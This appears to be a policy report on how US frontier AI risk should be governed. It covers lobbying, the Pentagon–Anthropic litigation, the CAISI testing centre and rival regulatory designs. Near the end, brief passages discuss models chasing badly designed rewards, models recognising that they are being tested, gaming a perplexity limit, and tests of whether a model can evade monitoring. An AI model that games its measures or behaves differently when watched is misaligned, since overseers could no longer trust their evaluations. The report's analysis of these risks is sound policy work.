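Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the interests of the industry they govern. An AI company could benefit from weak rules that let it do what it likes, or from strict rules that keep smaller competitors out. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking both.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what policymakers pay attention to), and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily. These are informed opinions, and the study did not measure whether lobbying changed any particular law.

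The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* questions whether such spending is as effective as politicians fear, because there is little evidence that a similar cryptocurrency industry fund swung elections. Politicians who fear the spending may still change how they vote.

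Critics from different backgrounds argue that safety rules protect incumbents. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had opposed licensing, called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors can also profit from lighter rules, so his motives need the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

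Von Thun and Loke both accept that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, and some of the companies' decisions support this. Anthropic, for example, risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to drop two restrictions on military use, when a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found cheaper ways to do it.

A sincere warning about AI risk can still lead to a rule that benefits the person who gives it. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to buy a $10 million audit each year. The audit would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Even if executives at the larger company supported the law only because they feared a catastrophe, it would remove some of their competitors. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the law only to developers of the most capable models,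 who can usually afford an audit.

The government can also favour large companies without any lobbying. In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish its secret framework for reviewing new models. Stan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, in which the signatories argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework.

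The letter's argument is convincing for a small developer of closed models. A large company that officials invited to read the framework can plan its tests and launch date around it, while a small developer has to guess whether the framework covers its model. The argument is weaker for developers of open-weight models, which the framework excludes.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

A contract dispute provides the most serious evidence of how officials use their power over AI companies. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary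 Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use a law that treats a company as essential to national security and forces it to supply its product.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Hegseth issued the formal designations in the following days under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

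| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Whether the supplier must have a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because of a dispute over contract terms |
| Whether Anthropic had a right to be heard first | Yes | No, a process afterwards was enough |
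| Result | The court cancelled the designation and the wider bans | The other designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government justified three actions against Anthropic with only a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of them. The memorandum relied on a claim the government later abandoned, that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery. Lin also noted that after calling Anthropic a danger, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". She ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Her order leaves the government free to choose another supplier, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports.

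The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" the product, whatever Anthropic's reason. The majority also noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, which suggested that the contract, not the criticism, had caused the break. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

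The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in their defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The Pentagon's side has a good democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. Nobody elected Amodei, and an army that depends on a supplier's permission has a weakness. But this justifies buying from another supplier, not Hegseth's original ban, which would have required a contractor that makes boots for the army to stop using Claude in its payroll department.

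The dispute also affects civilian decisions about risk. If officials can punish a company for refusing to remove a safeguard, other companies may remove theirs without public debate. The appeals court doubted that the designation had done Anthropic much harm, because the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion, but a smaller company might not survive the same treatment.

### Checks on the government

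The Cato Institute argues that the president can take a model off the market without having to meet a set threshold, publish reasons or allow an appeal. It cites Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead the White House's new AI task force and who wrote the four-page memorandum about Anthropic. Michael said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Such a threat can make a voluntary agreement compulsory in practice, as critics said of the GPT-5.6 preview.

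Cato goes too far in concluding that a company in this position can't turn to the courts. Anthropic did, and within about a month, in March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. The court in Washington refused similar protection in April and took until September to decide. Even a successful lawsuit can come too late for a model that rivals may match within months.

An independent government tester could help the public judge the companies' claims and the White House's reasons for stopping a release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. But officials had pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware links this to White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic, although Burns had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head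 of CAISI's parent institute now runs the centre temporarily.

The centre, since renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

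The former officials spoke anonymously, and there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But if the centre doesn't publish its findings, outsiders couldn't tell if someone had. The public can read METR's criticism of Anthropic, with some redactions, while the government's recent tests of the same company's models remain private. Members of Congress have drafted legislation to give the centre permanent legal standing, which would make it harder for a president to close it or change its purpose. An explicit duty to publish would do more to show whether the White House had changed its findings.

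## What other ways of deciding have been proposed?

A duty to publish test results would fix one fault in the American system, but many critics want to change much more of it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) offered a way to judge the alternatives in August 2026, the week the White House framework was due. De Mooy accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release, and tests a review by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

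| Question | De Mooy's standard |
|---|---|
| What does the review cover? | Officials publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one |
| How long can it last? | There is a maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets access? | Officials publish the criteria for organisations that receive a model early |
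| How can a developer appeal? | The developer gets written reasons, a path out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority |
| What does the public learn? | Officials publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and announce any restriction promptly |

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that publishing a test would help attackers. De Mooy answers that American export rules have for decades listed the encryption strengths and processor speeds that require a licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified.

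Releasing a model by default when time runs out is more debatable, because a dangerous model could be released if officials are too slow. But without that rule, officials could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. De Mooy's standard at least requires them to name the law they are using.

All five standards concern procedure, so a government could meet every one of them and still accept far too much risk, or hardly any. It therefore also matters who would set the level of risk under each proposal.

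### Licensing by a public agency

Under a licensing law, a developer would need an agency's permission before releasing a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. Congress would define which models or companies the law covered and which factors the agency had to consider. The agency would turn those factors into a standard, then approve each application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The agency would therefore set the acceptable level of risk, much as Britain's nuclear regulator does, though Congress could overrule it.

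A law could also separate the job of setting the threshold for a covered model from the job of deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The 2026 executive order gives both jobs to the NSA's director, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Officials would still make the final decision, and the federal standards institute would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

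Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who called the 2026 arrangements an informal licensing regime, opposes a central regulator, partly because of how broad its scope would be. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes the problems AI raises as astonishingly broad, because the technology is as general as intelligence itself. An agency that licensed it would have some control over a tool that people use to write, design, research and run companies.

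Ball's other concern is concentrated power. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that AI is much more likely to turn out badly if only a few groups can use the best models. Those groups would probably be powerful already, and would include the federal government. He also thinks developers need large-scale public use to learn which safeguards work, so officials who wait for proof of safety may be blocking the public use that would provide it.

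Some of Ball's complaints stem from the lack of a standard. He writes that when nobody knows what would satisfy the government, it will refuse every request for release. A statute with published criteria and a deadline would fix that. An administration could still find reasons to refuse a company it disliked, but a written standard and an appeal to a court would make this harder. Leaving the decision to companies also concentrates power, in the hands of a few executives whom voters can't remove.

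### Private certifiers

Ball's alternative is a market in private regulators. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. That body would check whether the developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when customers misused its models.

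Each private body would decide how much risk its standard allowed, within bounds the government set. Ball wants several bodies so that they can compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They could also pass safety information between companies, which might breach antitrust law if they shared it directly.

But a certifier's customers would be the developers, not the people at risk. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win customers, but officials would have to notice that a certifier had become too lenient, which takes much of the expertise that a public agency would need.

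The reward may also be too small to change much. The hypothetical model from earlier in the report would cause an expected $12.2 million of harm a year. Even if courts made the developer pay for all of it, protection from those claims would save it only that much a year on average, plus legal fees. A company that earns billions would not accept a long delay or an expensive safeguard for that. Meanwhile, the families of people killed by a misused model would lose their claim against the company that built it.

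### Regulating companies instead of models

People also disagree about what a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The law might identify these developers by their yearly spending on AI research or computing power. If Congress set the threshold at $1 billion, a company that spent more would have duties covering everything it did, including models it never released, its protection of secret algorithms, and its defences against employees sabotaging safety systems.

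Besides becoming outdated as computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold can miss powerful models, because developers now improve them after the main stage of training, using methods that may need little extra computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to the company's own disclosure in December. A rule that applied only to models above that figure, which California uses, would miss most of a leading developer's models from that year.

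Company-based rules could also miss a small firm that modifies a powerful open-weight model cheaply enough to stay below the spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim their approach should be the only one, and they deliberately leave open how strict the duties should be. Their proposal therefore determines who must follow the rules, but not who decides how much risk is acceptable.

### The Great American AI Act

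On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed attempt at a federal law, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes its safety rules for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Each developer would set its own risk thresholds and have deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and licensed private verifiers would audit it twice a year.

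So the draft combines private auditors like Ball's with the approach of California's SB 53, in which the company chooses how much risk to accept. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it for three years. The centre's guidelines would remain voluntary.

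Most of the opposition concerned a clause that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this restriction "a generational mistake" because states have acted when Congress stalled. Supporters reply that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies.

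According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft's sponsors split most of it into 11 bills, which a House committee approved in July. None had reached the full House by 17 September. The sponsors put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January will expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan's version may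 do better in the next Congress.

### Leaving the price of risk to courts and insurers

A government could also set no limit in advance and instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. Under negligence law, a company owes compensation if it failed to take reasonable care and someone was hurt as a result. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have been expected to prevent, an approach Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

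In the invented example, three more months of safety work would prevent one expected death a year, valued at $6.1 million. A developer that skipped the work would probably be negligent if it cost $1 million, but probably not if it cost $500 million. Judges and juries would therefore set the acceptable level of risk, one case at a time and after the harm had happened.

With insurance, some of that judgement would happen earlier. An insurer that expected to pay for 2 deaths a year would charge at least $12.2 million, and might offer a discount for better safeguards. Unlike most auditors, the insurer would have its own money at stake if the risk estimate was wrong. But a developer could still impose any risk it could afford to insure, even without the consent of the people exposed to it.

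This system works best for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud or bad medical advice. An epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would cost about $8.5 trillion at the same price per life, roughly nine times Anthropic's reported valuation. A company can't lose more than it has, so beyond a certain point a larger possible disaster gives it no more reason to be careful, and nobody could sue after an extinction. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps what the industry owes for one accident.

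A victim would also struggle to prove the case against a developer, because a criminal would usually have caused the harm directly. In 2024, California's legislature tried to clarify the duty with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties. The governor vetoed the bill.

Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". This is almost the reverse of Ball's bargain, in which companies comply in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Amodei's version protects victims better, but it has to be compulsory, because a company would gain little legal protection by complying voluntarily.

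### What the US Constitution allows

A compulsory American scheme would have to survive challenges in court. De Mooy points out that a president can't create a licensing system by executive order without powers Congress has already granted. Congress can't give an agency unlimited power either, because since 1928 the Supreme Court has required it to supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking one, but in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it held that an agency needs clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political significance. If Congress wants an agency to be able to stop a model worth billions of dollars, it should write that power explicitly into the law.

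Giving government power to private bodies can be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it allowed a private company to help run a telecommunications fund because a government agency kept control. Ball's certifiers would probably be legal under this reasoning, since joining would be voluntary and the government would oversee them. A compulsory private audit would be on safer legal ground if a public official made the final decision.

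Free speech could be the larger obstacle, especially for open weights. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the government couldn't make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption code, because the code was speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges issued another. However, judges could treat a model's weights as part of a machine, because they are billions of numbers that convey no idea to a reader, whereas a programmer can read source code. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers has an even weaker claim to be publishing something.

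If courts did treat a model's release as speech, licensing might still be possible with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, prove that a ban was justified and go promptly to a judge. A licensing law that met these requirements would include much of what De Mooy wants on deadlines and appeals.

### Plans from inside the industry

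On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone would still have to choose the speed, but such tools might let rivals confirm that each was keeping to the one they agreed on. That would weaken the argument that a company that slows down out of caution only hands the lead to a less careful one.

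Amodei proposed a way to choose it four months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models and audit the companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could block its release, its training or its internal use.
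- Independent evaluators would get employee-like access.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.
- Officials could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

Under this plan, federal law would set a minimum, and states could mostly go further. Public officials would decide which risks are unacceptable, and their authority would cover models that a company keeps to itself. This goes well beyond the White House accord, which relies on companies' promises. But the plan gives no number or method for deciding which risks are unacceptable.

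The wait would slow AI development most when the danger of runaway progress was greatest. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each major new model. A wait of two to three months would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months, cutting the pace by 25% to 33%. If AI systems later shortened the work to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to three or four months, cutting the pace by 67% to 75%. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which made a model "much more capable", so the rule would need to measure progress over time.

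The blogger thezvi supports the plan but doubts that its risk assessments and audits would be very effective, because any large developer could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing the real problems. Anthropic already writes one framework to comply with SB 53 and a separate policy that it treats as its main one.

Others think the plan is far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar promotes a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. Congress would set the limit, but someone would still have to decide which systems crossed it. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on other countries refusing to stop. thezvi points out that it would help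 to know whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone.

### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, a ceiling on how capable AI may become relative to people. The ceiling would apply even if the AI seemed to have the right goals, because people might not be able to control a system far beyond their understanding. Developers could raise it in steps if they showed at each step that their safeguards were adequate. The first step would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman adds that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, but doesn't explain how.

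OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Suppose a test sentence ends with "sat down", and a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.5 and then "down" a probability of 0.125. Multiplying these gives 0.0625, and the square root, used because there are two words, is 0.25. Perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a perplexity of 2.5. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is also lower for better models.

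OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company promise not to train a model beyond a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. The limit could be set using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a single number that reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, and a company can measure it before the later stages of training. But it doesn't show how a model compares with a person, which is what the limit is supposed to control.

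Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Capability scores for four OpenAI models, taken from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI, show how much this can matter.

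| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit at that level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. Such a limit would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

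Kaplan next objects that companies could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite, so it would appear extremely weak. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

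Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's recent models with more pretraining did better on its automated tests for misalignment, although Kaplan cautions that they may have been better at recognising that they were being tested. He would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a wait before a new model helps build its successor.

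These objections show that a perplexity limit would be incomplete, but it could still be useful. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a limit could roughly halve the speed of progress.

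Larsen and colleagues would support the limit for that reason if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki did not name one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. AI could then improve very quickly if the limit ended suddenly or a thief stole the methods.

### How the designs compare

Company-based regulation isn't in the table because a legislature could combine it with any of these designs. A high rating is good for expertise, speed, accountability and appeal, but bad for exposure to capture.

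| Design | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Appeal | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public licensing agency | Medium: it can demand company data but must compete with companies for staff | Low: every covered model waits for a decision | High: elected legislators can change its standard | High: a court can review a refusal | Medium: lobbyists have a single target, but its rules are public |
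| Ball's private certifiers | High: they can hire specialists and try different methods | High: they can update standards without a new law | Low: the public can reach them only through the government | Medium: a developer can try another certifier, but victims lose some claims | High: developers choose who checks them |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Medium: outside auditors check companies' work | Medium: companies can revise thresholds quickly, but Congress is slow | Medium: companies must report incidents but choose their own limits | Low: people at risk have no clear way to contest a company's threshold | High: companies set the limits that auditors check |
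| Liability and insurance | Low: juries rely on competing experts | Low: courts act after the harm | Medium: trials are public, but each verdict covers one case | High: the losing side can go to a higher court | Low: many different judges and juries decide |
| Amodei's plan | High: evaluators see inside the company | Medium: officials can act before training, but testing takes time | Medium: officials answer to an elected government but have no defined limit to apply | Medium: he wants a clear procedure but doesn't describe an appeal | Medium: a leading company's chief executive wrote it, but states could be stricter |
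| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Medium: developers have the data, but the measure misses later training | High: companies can adopt them without a law | Low: nobody outside has the job of enforcing them | Low: the proposal names no one to hear a dispute | High: the companies would agree on their own ceiling |
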